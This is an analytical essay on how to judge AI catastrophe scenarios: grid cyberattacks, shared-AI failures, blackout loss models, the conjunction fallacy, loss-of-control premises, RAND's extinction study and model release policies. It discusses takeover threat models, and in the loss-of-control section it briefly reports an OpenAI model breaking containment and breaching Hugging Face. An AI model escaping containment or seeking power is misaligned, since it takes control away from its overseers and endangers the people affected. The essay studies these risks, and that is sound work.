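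Stuxnet is also a single operation against a secret facility. The attackers who cut off power in Ukraine only had to interrupt service for a few hours, and Stuxnet's budget doesn't show what that cost. The case supports the claim that lasting physical damage takes more than code better than it supports a general estimate of what attacking infrastructure costs.

### The warnings of 2026

Not all attacks on operational technology (OT) need a state's budget. *Cyberattacks target US infrastructure, and other cybersecurity news*, written by Joshi for the World Economic Forum, summarises a 2026 joint advisory from several US agencies about hackers attacking industrial devices connected to the public internet in energy, water and local government systems. The agencies said the attacks had escalated during the conflict in the Middle East and in several cases had disrupted operations and cost the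 victims money.

Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, gave a similar warning in March. He told McDonnell (2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*) that adversaries have more targets as the grid expands to supply AI data centres. McDonnell also noted that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale grid breach.

These warnings count against any claim that only operations as large as Stuxnet can disrupt physical services. They are much weaker evidence against GovAI's estimate, which concerns disruption lasting days at many sites at once, because a hacker who disrupts one water plant has not shown the ability to disrupt a hundred.

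The warnings apply more directly to smaller disasters. GovAI considers a $10 billion attack on the grid qualitatively easier than a $100 billion one, and thinks $10 billion may be a more useful level for setting capability thresholds. If damage rises in proportion to the number of people affected, a $10 billion attack would leave about ten million people without power for a week. That is still more than a thousand times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015.

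It is harder to say how far AI is already involved. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, says that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The report is based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure operators, government and security companies. The participants may know about attacks that never become public, but roundtables cannot establish how many such attacks have occurred or how many would have failed without AI.

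### When the AI inside a service fails

Grid operators have to keep generation and demand in balance from minute to minute. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes how AI models help by learning how demand varies with weather, holidays and economic activity, then predicting it for areas as small as a single building. Forecasts of sharp peaks, hours to days ahead, let operators schedule reserves and avoid strain that can lead to rolling blackouts. A forecast that was far too low on a very hot day would leave them with too little in reserve. This is the simplest kind of accident, and experienced staff might well catch the error.

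In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued joint guidance on such uses. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists model drift and bypassed safety processes among the risks. A model drifts when the equipment or conditions change and it no longer matches them, so it can be accurate when installed and unreliable two years later without ever failing suddenly. A safety process is bypassed when one of its steps no longer does its job, perhaps because people have come to trust the AI's output without it.

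The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) summarises the guidance's four principles. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI and train their staff in them, check that there is a business case for using AI in OT, set up governance that includes continuous testing of the models, and build in oversight and incident plans. Continuous testing can catch drift, which a test before installation would miss.

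In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe conditions that could turn a bad forecast at one utility from a local problem into a national one. A handful of private companies supply most of the AI technology. Infrastructure depends on AI, which itself depends on infrastructure because data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for a person to intervene when something goes wrong.

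When many utilities rely on the same AI model, they are more likely to fail at the same time, even if failures are no more frequent overall. Suppose that 100 utilities each use an AI system with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one utility a year has a failure, whether or not they share a model. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use one model with a flaw that affects them all together, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail in the same year. A utility in trouble can usually borrow crews and power from its neighbours, but not if the neighbours have the same fault.

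The two-way dependence mainly affects recovery. If a power company needs a remote AI service to restart its network, the data centre that runs the service must first have electricity and communications. A simple event tree would not show this dependence.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Neither AI nor an attacker caused the outage.

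The CrowdStrike outage is still the best precedent for the shared dependency in the accident scenario. Otherwise unrelated organisations failed on the same morning because they had all installed the same component to make themselves safer. The loss among those companies alone was about half of what NotPetya is thought to have cost worldwide. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update in under an hour and a half, but machines that had already crashed stayed down, and staff had to repair many of them one by one.

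The precedent does not extend to physical equipment, since most of the crashed machines were ordinary computers and the power stayed on. Pendleton and colleagues similarly distinguish between an AI model failing at a bank, which may give a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, and an AI-enabled control system failing at a utility, which may cause a power outage. To quantify the risk of the second kind of failure, an analyst would need a failure rate for AI in control systems, and most of these systems are too new to have one.

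Better records may be slow to arrive. Lee (2026) argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor the systems it runs on. Lee has a commercial interest in this claim as head of Dragos, which sells industrial security, but the claim is plausible. If it is right, operators may have trouble telling an AI fault from an attack or a worn-out part.

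### How duration sets the damage figure

The most detailed published account of what happens after the power fails is older than today's AI. Lloyd's, in *Business Blackout* (2015), worked with the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies on a fictional cyberattack that damages generators in the north-eastern United States. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power, and 93 million people with them. The attackers are human and use no AI. Lloyd's calls the scenario improbable and says it is not a prediction. It has three versions:

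| Time until 90% of power is back | Generators damaged | Equivalent days with the whole region dark | Direct losses | Total loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 50 | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 3 weeks | 50 | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 4 weeks | 100 | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The middle column adds up partial outages, so a day on which half the region has no power counts as half a day. This column accounts for most of the differences between the versions. The same number of generators fail in the first two versions, but in the second the damage to each is worse and power returns more slowly, and the total loss more than doubles.

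The direct losses are the value of the electricity that homes, businesses and public bodies went without. They come to $16.1 billion per full day without power in all three versions. Lloyd's writes that each extra unit of lost electricity does less direct harm than the one before, but its published totals rise at a constant rate.

For the total, the modellers fed a series of shocks into a model of the whole economy. They assumed that the affected region would export nothing during the outage, and that consumption and labour productivity there would fall by half. The region has 29.5% of the US population and a quarter has about 91 days, so in the mildest version the shock to national consumption is

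0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78 / 91 ≈ 0.61% for the quarter.

The three versions also assume that market confidence falls by 5%, 10% and 20%. The total loss is the shortfall in the country's output over five years, compared with a forecast without the outage. It is 4.0 times the direct loss in the mildest version and 4.6 times in the worst, where the longer outage leads businesses and investors to go elsewhere. These multipliers depend on the assumed shocks, and the 50% fall in productivity is a round number.

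The damage estimate depends as much on which losses are counted as on how long the blackout lasts. Lloyd's mildest version involves about 350 million person-days without power, half as many as GovAI's, yet it costs well over twice as much. Lloyd's estimate works out to about $690 per person per day, and GovAI's to about $140. Lloyd's direct losses alone are about $170 per person per day, so the two estimates would roughly agree if GovAI's figure left out most of the later effects on the economy. At Lloyd's full rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would cause $100 billion in losses in about a day and a half, so a $100 billion attack requires a week-long blackout only under one way of counting the damage.

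### How the failure spreads

In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, electricity companies lose only $1.15 billion in sales, less than half a percent of the total loss. Nearly all the harm falls on people who depend on the electricity. Water supplies stop because the pumps have no power. Ports cannot load ships, so factories far outside the region run short of parts. Card payments fail, and there are too few working cash machines to replace them. Mobile networks run on backup power for some hours and then begin to shut down.

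Some of these failures prolong the blackout. Without phones, response agencies struggle to find out which areas are worst hit, so repairs slow down. Some losses also depend on whether the blackout outlasts backup supplies. Lloyd's assumes that generators at large cold stores have about two weeks' fuel, and that the share of sites losing their stock rises from 20% in the mildest version to around 40% in the worst.

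People die in the scenario from heat, accidents and failed hospital equipment, but the dollar figures don't include these deaths. Insurers would pay $21 billion to $71 billion, less than a tenth of the loss in each version.

Lloyd's judges the scenario to be within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to survive. If the chance were exactly one in 200 each year, the expected loss from the mildest version would be about $1.2 billion a year. Ordinary power cuts already cost the United States about $96 billion a year by the estimate Lloyd's uses, and two thirds of that comes from interruptions of five minutes or less. The blackout would add little to the average annual loss, but it is still a concern because the whole loss would arrive at once.

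Lloyd's has since published scenarios for other kinds of failure. In one, a cyberattack on payment systems causes a global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Lloyd's systemic risk scenario reveals potential cyberattack losses of $3.5tn*. In another, a solar storm disables infrastructure and costs the world between $1.2 trillion and $9.1 trillion (InsuranceERM, 2025). The storm scenario has no attacker, which supports the idea that the later links in the chain hardly depend on what started it. The similar scale of the losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Cambridge centre worked on the solar storm, blackout and Bashe ransomware scenarios, and any habit of its modellers would affect all three.

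### Which links have happened and which are assumed

Large blackouts have happened by accident, with no attacker involved. Lloyd's compares the cascade in its scenario to the one that struck the same part of North America in 2003, and mentions another in the south-western United States in 2011 that affected five million people.

| Link | Precedent | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack cuts off power | Ukraine in 2015, for hours; Caracas in 2026, on Georgia Tech's account | A group without a state behind it does the same with AI's help |
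| A cyberattack damages equipment | Stuxnet, at one facility | Damage to 50 or more generators in one attack |
| One faulty component fails in many organisations at once | The CrowdStrike outage | The component is an AI model that runs physical equipment |
| A failure cascades across a region | The blackouts of 2003 and 2011 | An attacker starts the cascade and keeps it going for a week |
| Other services fail along with the power | Ordinary blackouts, on a smaller scale | Water, payments and phones stay down for weeks across 15 states |
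| The economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars | None from a cyberattack on a grid | The size of the shocks and how long they last |

The attack scenario has better precedents for its initiating event, while the accident scenario has better precedents for its shared dependency. The largest numbers in both come from the bottom two rows, where the most important assumption is how quickly engineers could restore power. That depends on spare parts, repair crews and the ability to work without computers, all of which an analyst can investigate without knowing anything about AI.

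## How to test whether a scenario is plausible

Like most catastrophe scenarios, the blackout scenarios combine recorded events with events assumed by the author. Six questions help a reader judge whether such a scenario is plausible without building a full risk model. A poor answer to one question doesn't rule a scenario out, but it shows where the case is weak.

| Question | Passing | Failing |
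|---|---|---|
| Has something like it happened, and how often? | Most links have precedents of similar size, and someone has counted them | The precedents are much smaller, or alike only in theme |
| Which step is the bottleneck, and does AI ease it? | Evidence shows that AI helps with the hardest step | AI helps with steps that were already easy |
| Does anyone both want the outcome and have the means? | One group has both, or would with AI | The willing are unable and the able are unwilling |
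| What would defenders do meanwhile? | The harm outruns or survives a realistic response | The harm occurs only if nobody reacts |
| Do independent methods give the same order of magnitude? | Different people using different evidence agree within about a factor of ten | They disagree widely, or agree because they share inputs |
| Which assumption, if changed, reverses the conclusion? | No reasonable change to a single assumption does | One doubtful assumption carries the result |

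### Precedents, bottlenecks and motives

A precedent has to match the scenario in size as well as in kind. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015, but a $100 billion blackout would be thousands of times larger, so the Ukrainian attack is little help in estimating how often one would occur. The worm scenario has a better precedent in NotPetya, which did damage on the scale in question. Anything unprecedented fails this test, including things that later happen. A scenario that fails is not necessarily improbable, but its probability cannot be estimated from past events.

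Help with the hardest step of an attack, the bottleneck, matters most because help with an easy step barely raises the chance of success. Suppose an attack has an easy step that succeeds 90% of the time and a hard step that then succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of completing both is 0.9%. An AI model that makes the easy step certain raises this to 1%, while a model that raises the hard step's success rate to 10% raises it to 9%. An impressive demonstration is therefore weak evidence until someone shows that it concerns the hard step.

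An author can make a scenario look more plausible than it is by taking the motive from one group and the means from another. Some hobbyist hackers would release a destructive worm but cannot make one, and the most capable states could make one but would not release it. Chin uses the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and infected 17 others, as a precedent for biological attacks. The perpetrator had both the motive and the means. Investigators concluded that this person had specialist knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, a rare combination among people who want to kill strangers. An author who argues that AI would enlarge this group needs evidence about access to equipment as well as about knowledge.

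In an accident scenario, no one has to intend the harm, so the analyst asks who would install the system and why they would keep using it once it began to fail.

### Defenders, second opinions and weak assumptions

Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models assume a fixed defence against a likely attack. Real attacks can last for weeks while attackers and defenders respond to each other, and both sides' methods change from month to month. An analyst can at least compare the speed of the attack with that of the response. Patching takes weeks or months, so it does little against a worm that spreads in a day, but an attack that needs a year of preparation at a hundred sites gives defenders many chances to notice. A good scenario includes the likely response and the reasons it would come too late or not be enough.

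Jackson and colleagues expect AI risk assessment to need several models of the same danger, much as weather forecasters combine several forecasts. Analysts can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions agree on it, and they learn which assumptions matter most when the models disagree. Agreement on rankings can also be useful when the totals differ. For example, two models might estimate yearly damage at $1 billion and $10 billion but still agree on which of three safeguards would prevent the most harm.

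But estimates with similar totals can still differ on the causes. The worm estimates, for example, were similar in size but attributed the harm to different attackers.

To find which assumption a result depends on most, an analyst varies each one across its plausible range while holding the others fixed. For example, there are two published estimates of what a blackout costs per person. Using the Lloyd's figure, a $100 billion blackout needs only a fifth as much disruption as GovAI estimated. That is still about 3,000 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015, so the conclusion that such an attack would far exceed any precedent holds with either figure. The panel's baseline estimate of worm damage is much more sensitive to its assumptions, because so much of it may come from the tiny probability of trillion-dollar losses.

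### Why detail misleads

The probability that two things both happen cannot exceed the probability of either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. This holds whether or not the details influence each other. People nevertheless often judge a more detailed scenario to be more probable.

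Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described a fictional woman, Linda, as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student with a deep concern for social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The students seem to have judged how well each answer resembled Linda.

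In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also asked 245 students and 115 participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. Some people saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome with a cause. The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome | Outcome alone | With a cause attached |
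|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, with an earthquake in California |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, with a Russian invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. If Russia did invade Poland, a break in diplomatic relations would seem quite likely, and that impression raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen. Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students thought it more likely that a man under investigation had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all.

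A named culprit, a motive and a date make an AI scenario seem more likely. The scenario still needs some of that detail, because readers can't dispute a step that has been left out. Tversky and Kahneman valued scenarios for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way to estimate probability. Numerical detail can also mislead. Jackson and colleagues report doubts among specialists about very fine-grained risk models, whose results can look accurate while depending on poorly supported assumptions.

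### Disputes about the experiments

Critics have argued that the students understood the question differently from the experimenters. "Linda is a bank teller" may seem to imply that she is not a feminist when it appears next to the longer option, and "probable" in everyday use can mean something close to "believable".

Tversky and Kahneman had tested some of these readings. When people rated each statement separately on a nine-point scale, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. The figure fell to 57% when the other statement read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". It was 56% when people chose which statement to bet on, and 36% on the rating scale among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. In a separate study, practising doctors ranked a combination of symptoms as more likely than one of its component symptoms 91%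 of the time on average. Nearly all the doctors who were asked confirmed they had understood that a patient with one symptom could also have others. Misunderstanding may therefore explain part of the original 85%, but hardly all of it.

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman and their critics agree that people make this mistake much less often when they estimate numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting makes it easier to see that one group contains the other, while their critics thought it leaves less room to misread the question. On either explanation, an analyst would do better to ask "in how many of 1,000 such years would this happen?" than "how probable is it?"

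Another objection to the forecasting results is that each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about an invasion of Poland may have learned of a route that the others had not considered. If so, the others' lack of imagination made their 0.14% estimate too low. The two averages can't both be right, but they don't show which group was closer. Anyone who commissions estimates can use the same design, giving one panel only the outcome and another the full scenario. If the full scenario gets the higher estimate, at least one panel is wrong, and the analyst should ask the first panel which routes it considered.

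### The danger of listing too few pathways

Suppose there are fifty separate routes to some disaster, each with a one-in-500 chance of occurring in a given year. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

An analyst who thinks of three routes and adds up their probabilities gets 0.6%. Tversky and Kahneman also warned of this error. People who judge by scenarios tend to rate a plan's success through a series of likely steps as more probable than a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable.

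Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of possible scenarios and there is no objective standard for how many are enough. An analyst may leave out familiar routes to harm to save time, which is a separate problem from failing to imagine an event.

Each of the fifty routes is an improbable example of a fairly probable class of events. Similarly, a large city will almost certainly have a fatal road accident this year, but a prediction that names the street, the hour and the drivers will almost certainly be wrong. Showing that one of the fifty routes is impossible lowers the total probability by about 0.2 percentage points.

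An objection is much stronger if it applies to a step that every route shares. If all fifty routes require something with only a 1% chance of happening, their combined probability cannot exceed 1%, and adding more routes that require it doesn't raise that limit. GovAI's argument about the grid is an objection of this kind, because coordinating many skills against many targets is difficult in any very large attack, whichever region the attacker chooses.

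The opposite mistake is to give a specific example the probability of its whole class. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts in the MIT survey gave a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities or doing harm that could kill millions of people. But the survey's definition of catastrophe also covered large financial losses, so the experts' 21% applied to a broader class. The chance of millions of deaths must be lower unless every catastrophe they had in mind was that deadly.

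### The premises behind loss of control

Loss of human control over AI is the hardest case for these tests. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in Science, warned that it could be irreversible. Nobody has observed it, so there is no base rate, and even people who expect it have trouble describing it. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, as finding it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios".

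Chin separates a sudden version of the takeover scenario from a gradual one. The sudden version begins with an AI system that rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people, perhaps by improving itself. It rests on two ideas from philosophy. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine high intelligence with almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would have a reason to seek it. Proponents conclude that a takeover would happen by default. They usually leave out the physical steps, which Chin illustrates with a fictional story that ends in human extinction.

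In the gradual version, employers adopt AI because it is useful, and it displaces workers until many people cannot afford what they need to live. No single system causes this. Chin's pathway ends in a loss of human autonomy, which can happen without extinction.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and co-authors, reduces the argument for extinction to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. There are four ways for the argument to fail:

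- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming that powerful;
- humanity bans the research;
- powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity;
- people can reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

Humanity survives if any one of these holds. If a, b, c and d are their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, then

P(extinction) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

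If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working, an invented value, the formula gives about a 6% chance that all four fail, and lowering each value to 10% raises the result to about 66%. Two people can therefore accept the same argument and reach results that differ tenfold because one of them expects every safeguard to be weak. They can at least use the formula to see which of the four estimates to discuss.

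### Loss of control under the six tests

**Precedents.** Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the armed forces overthrew an elected government whose share of the vote had risen to 44% six months before. Chin compares a gradual loss to the Flash Crash of 2010, when interacting trading programs helped to erase almost $1 trillion from US share values. Prices fell and recovered within half an hour, though the switch to automated trading had taken years. These cases show that an institution can lose control quickly and with little warning. Neither can be used to estimate how often AI would cause such a loss, and people carried out the coup. A closer precedent came in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios. The incident is evidence for an early step in the scenario, in which a developer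 fails to contain a system, but that step is far from humanity permanently losing control.

The sudden version faces a technical bottleneck because it requires abilities well beyond those on record. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that systems at the time could not cause a loss of control. That report came out before Claude Mythos and Astra, so it is better evidence about early 2026 than about the end of the year. The gradual version has no comparable technical obstacle and depends more on how far employers and governments choose to go.

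**Motives.** The orthogonality thesis shows at most that an AI could have a dangerous goal. It does not establish how often training produces one, and much of the disagreement over the sudden version of the scenario is about that frequency. In the gradual version, nobody needs to want the outcome, because each company has an ordinary commercial reason for its part in it.

**Defenders.** A rapid takeover would leave defenders little time to respond. A gradual one would give them years, but people might not want to stop something that was making them money. Chin therefore expects protection against a gradual takeover to come mostly from managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's economic needs. If governments replaced lost wages, people would not reach the point in Chin's scenario where they can't afford to live, although they might still lose influence.

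Independent methods of judging whether these scenarios are plausible have not agreed. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to human survival, experts gave AI-caused extinction a much higher probability than superforecasters did, and months of debate did not resolve the disagreement. One participating superforecaster noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many fellow superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype. The tournament also predates today's models, so neither group's figure deserves much weight now.

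**Decisive assumptions.** Changing any one of several premises could reverse the conclusion, and none of them has a measured value. A simulation would therefore mostly return whatever values were assumed. This is a good reason for SaferAI's choice to take a much more qualitative approach to loss of control than it took in its nine numerical models of cyberattacks.

### RAND's study of extinction

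RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. Its researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A disaster that left survivors able to rebuild the population did not count. This is a very hard standard to meet, because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

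The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion for each of its three scenarios:

| Scenario | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | The team could not tell whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | This is a true extinction threat, but AI's part in bringing it about is unclear |

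The team also found that, in every scenario, an AI system would need to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. Yet he thinks someone could plausibly create a system that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

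A summary such as "it would be very hard" makes these results sound more reassuring than they are. The report calls the heating scenario a potential falsification of its own hypothesis. It also acknowledges that an adversary could combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that nothing limits an advanced AI system to three methods. It is right that the list is incomplete. But the four conditions are meant to apply to every method, so a critic can refute that part of the argument only by showing that one of the conditions is unnecessary.

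The group's other objection, that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone, comes closer to doing so. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of its population. An AI system that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. It could also have people maintain its machines in the meantime, which would postpone the need to meet RAND's fourth condition, perhaps for a long time.

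The Rotterdam example is weaker than it seems, however, because the death toll shows only how much killing it took to force the surrender. It doesn't reflect the power behind the threat, which was an army that had already invaded. A reader who commented on the reply also pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its question to ways of killing everyone. Its findings are therefore evidence about extinction, and they leave open whether people could lose control and survive.

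Changing an assumption can alter one of RAND's nuclear findings without affecting another. According to ABC News, RAND says strict safeguards mean that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decision. The finding that nuclear war would leave survivors depends on how many weapons exist and how widely people are spread across the planet, not on those safeguards.

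### What the two sides disagree about

People who find loss of control credible usually make a claim about a class of events. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* quotes a researcher who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" and expects AI to surpass human intelligence in all areas in roughly five years unless people change course. The researcher thinks humanity could then lose power, quickly or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. Someone who holds this view need not defend any particular story, since a much more capable system might find a route that no person has thought of. This is a legitimate way to argue, but the argument then depends entirely on the premises that the routes share.

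Sceptics doubt those premises. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments are unsound, calling them "sci-fi" and saying that they help AI companies to recruit. The benefit to recruitment may explain why companies repeat the arguments, but it doesn't affect whether they are correct. Similarly, Coxon's resignation shows that he is sincere but adds no evidence for his view. Vermeer takes a position between Coxon's and Guerrero-Saade's, saying that he finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible than AI doom, but that it is not absurd to think AI could kill everyone.

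The Existential Risk Observatory concedes that calculation would do little to prove or disprove its scenario. Evidence about its premises is easier to imagine. Researchers can study how often training gives a system goals its developers did not intend, and whether the developers notice. Economists can track how much income and influence people keep as companies adopt AI. This evidence would not produce a base rate for losing control, but it could change the estimates of people who now put the probability at 10% or 50%.

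## What a scenario can and cannot justify

Even if researchers agreed that the chance of losing control of AI was 10%, that figure alone would not determine whether to test models more thoroughly, delay their release or stop building them. The decision also depends on what each measure would achieve, what it would cost and how much risk people are willing to accept. The same is true for scenarios involving worms and blackouts.

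### From testing to halting

People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from a catastrophe scenario. In this table, each needs more support than the one above it.

| Conclusion | Premises the scenario leaves open |
|---|---|
| Test for the capability | A model might soon have it, and an affordable test could detect it |
| Prepare safeguards | The safeguards would work, and they take too long to build to wait for proof |
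| Set a capability threshold | How much risk the capability adds, and how much is acceptable |
| Restrict a release | Attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, the restriction would stop enough of them, and other users would lose less than it saves |
| Halt development | No milder measure would be enough, other developers would stop too, and the harm avoided outweighs the benefits given up |

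Testing needs the least support because it costs little and does hardly any damage if the scenario is wrong. Suppose a test costs $1 million, a new model has a 5% chance of having the dangerous capability, and a developer who found out in time could prevent $100 million of harm. The test is then worth about $5 million, and would break even at a 1% chance. But it is worth nothing to a company that would release the model whatever the result.

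Safeguards cost more, but they can be useful even if the scenario that prompted them never happens. Holden Karnofsky points out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that many threat models call for the same precautions, such as protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft. Some of these precautions take years to put in place. Anthropic has said that its security and safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time.

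Setting a capability threshold requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The severity thresholds in laws and company policies do not supply that judgement, because they define how much harm counts as catastrophic but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. A computer worm that would cause $10 billion in damage exceeds a $1 billion threshold whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million.

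To justify restricting a release, a developer also has to consider what its rivals offer. After Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations in 2026, Risky Business' *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found it might be better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. If attackers could get equal help from GPT-5.5, restricting Mythos prevented little harm. But whether they could get that help depends on OpenAI's safeguards, and comparing the two models' abilities does not show how well those safeguards worked.

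Halting development needs the most justification. A company that stops on its own prevents little harm if a rival reaches the same capability a few months later. A halt that covered every developer would need enforcement, and everyone would lose whatever benefits the next models would have brought. Its supporters would also have to say what evidence would be enough to end it.

### The worm survey's three release policies

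Halstead and Righetti's worm survey shows how far a detailed scenario can take a decision about release. They asked respondents to compare three policies for a model that gives moderately skilled hackers the ability to make elite exploits:

- **Open release.** Anyone can download the model, and it has no safeguards.
- **Guarded access.** Users reach the model only through the company's servers. It refuses dangerous requests, and the company tries to fix within two weeks any universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the refusals across many topics. Its security would probably stop most opportunistic thieves.
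- **Early access for defenders.** The public gets the guarded version, while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of professional bug hunters get one without refusals. After four months anyone can download the model without safeguards.

Respondents estimated how much each alternative would change the risk of a worm attack costing more than $10 billion, compared with open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both early access and guarded access to lower the risk. Halstead and Righetti report high disagreement about the size of both effects, and some respondents expected only a small effect.

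Respondents thought guarded access would mainly stop lone hackers. A company that runs the model on its own servers can look for suspicious patterns of use, but it may struggle to tell a criminal from a legitimate security researcher. Many respondents worried that a capable group would steal the weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits as a service. The lone hackers could then buy from that group. Some respondents also thought companies use safety testing partly for show.

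The main objection to early access was that four months is too short, because defenders have a lot of software to protect and may find more flaws than they can fix. Rough arithmetic supports this. Google's Project Zero, which hunts for serious flaws, reported that software makers took an average of 52 days to fix those it disclosed in 2021. If a defender finds a flaw on the first day and the fix takes that long, users have about 70 days to install it before the open release. At the slow end of Halstead and Righetti's range for installing patches (90% of users within three months), about 17% of users would still be exposed on release day. For a flaw found on day 60, the share would be about 78%.

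Other respondents argued that the eventual open release cancels much of the benefit. A developer could avoid that by never making the unguarded version public. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests something like this by giving only selected defenders access to the most dangerous capabilities. That would answer the objection about open release but not the one about theft.

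The comparison is also of limited use to a single company. Under guarded access, respondents had to assume that all similar models were guarded too, and that the best open-weight models were no better than those of August 2024. They were therefore judging a rule that every leading developer follows. A company that guards its model alone gets less protection, and only until open models catch up. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that open models trail the most advanced ones by about six months. Partly for this reason, they advise companies to count only the harm expected in the first six to twelve months when setting capability thresholds for misuse.

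### Why the case is only prima facie

Halstead and Righetti conclude that there is a "prima facie case" for companies to test whether a model can make elite exploits, and to consider safeguards if it can. Such a case holds unless someone gives a good reason against it, and the evidence is strong enough to support one. Worms have done billions of dollars of damage before, and the main bottleneck appears to be making the exploit. The estimated marginal damage of $1 billion to $10 billion a year is far more than a test would cost, and testing would probably be worthwhile even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

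They do not recommend any one of the three release policies. The best choice depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, which they consider unclear, and a policy that keeps a model from attackers also keeps it from many defenders. The survey could not have settled the matter even if everyone had agreed, because it covered only the risk of worms and not what software companies, researchers and ordinary users would lose under each policy.

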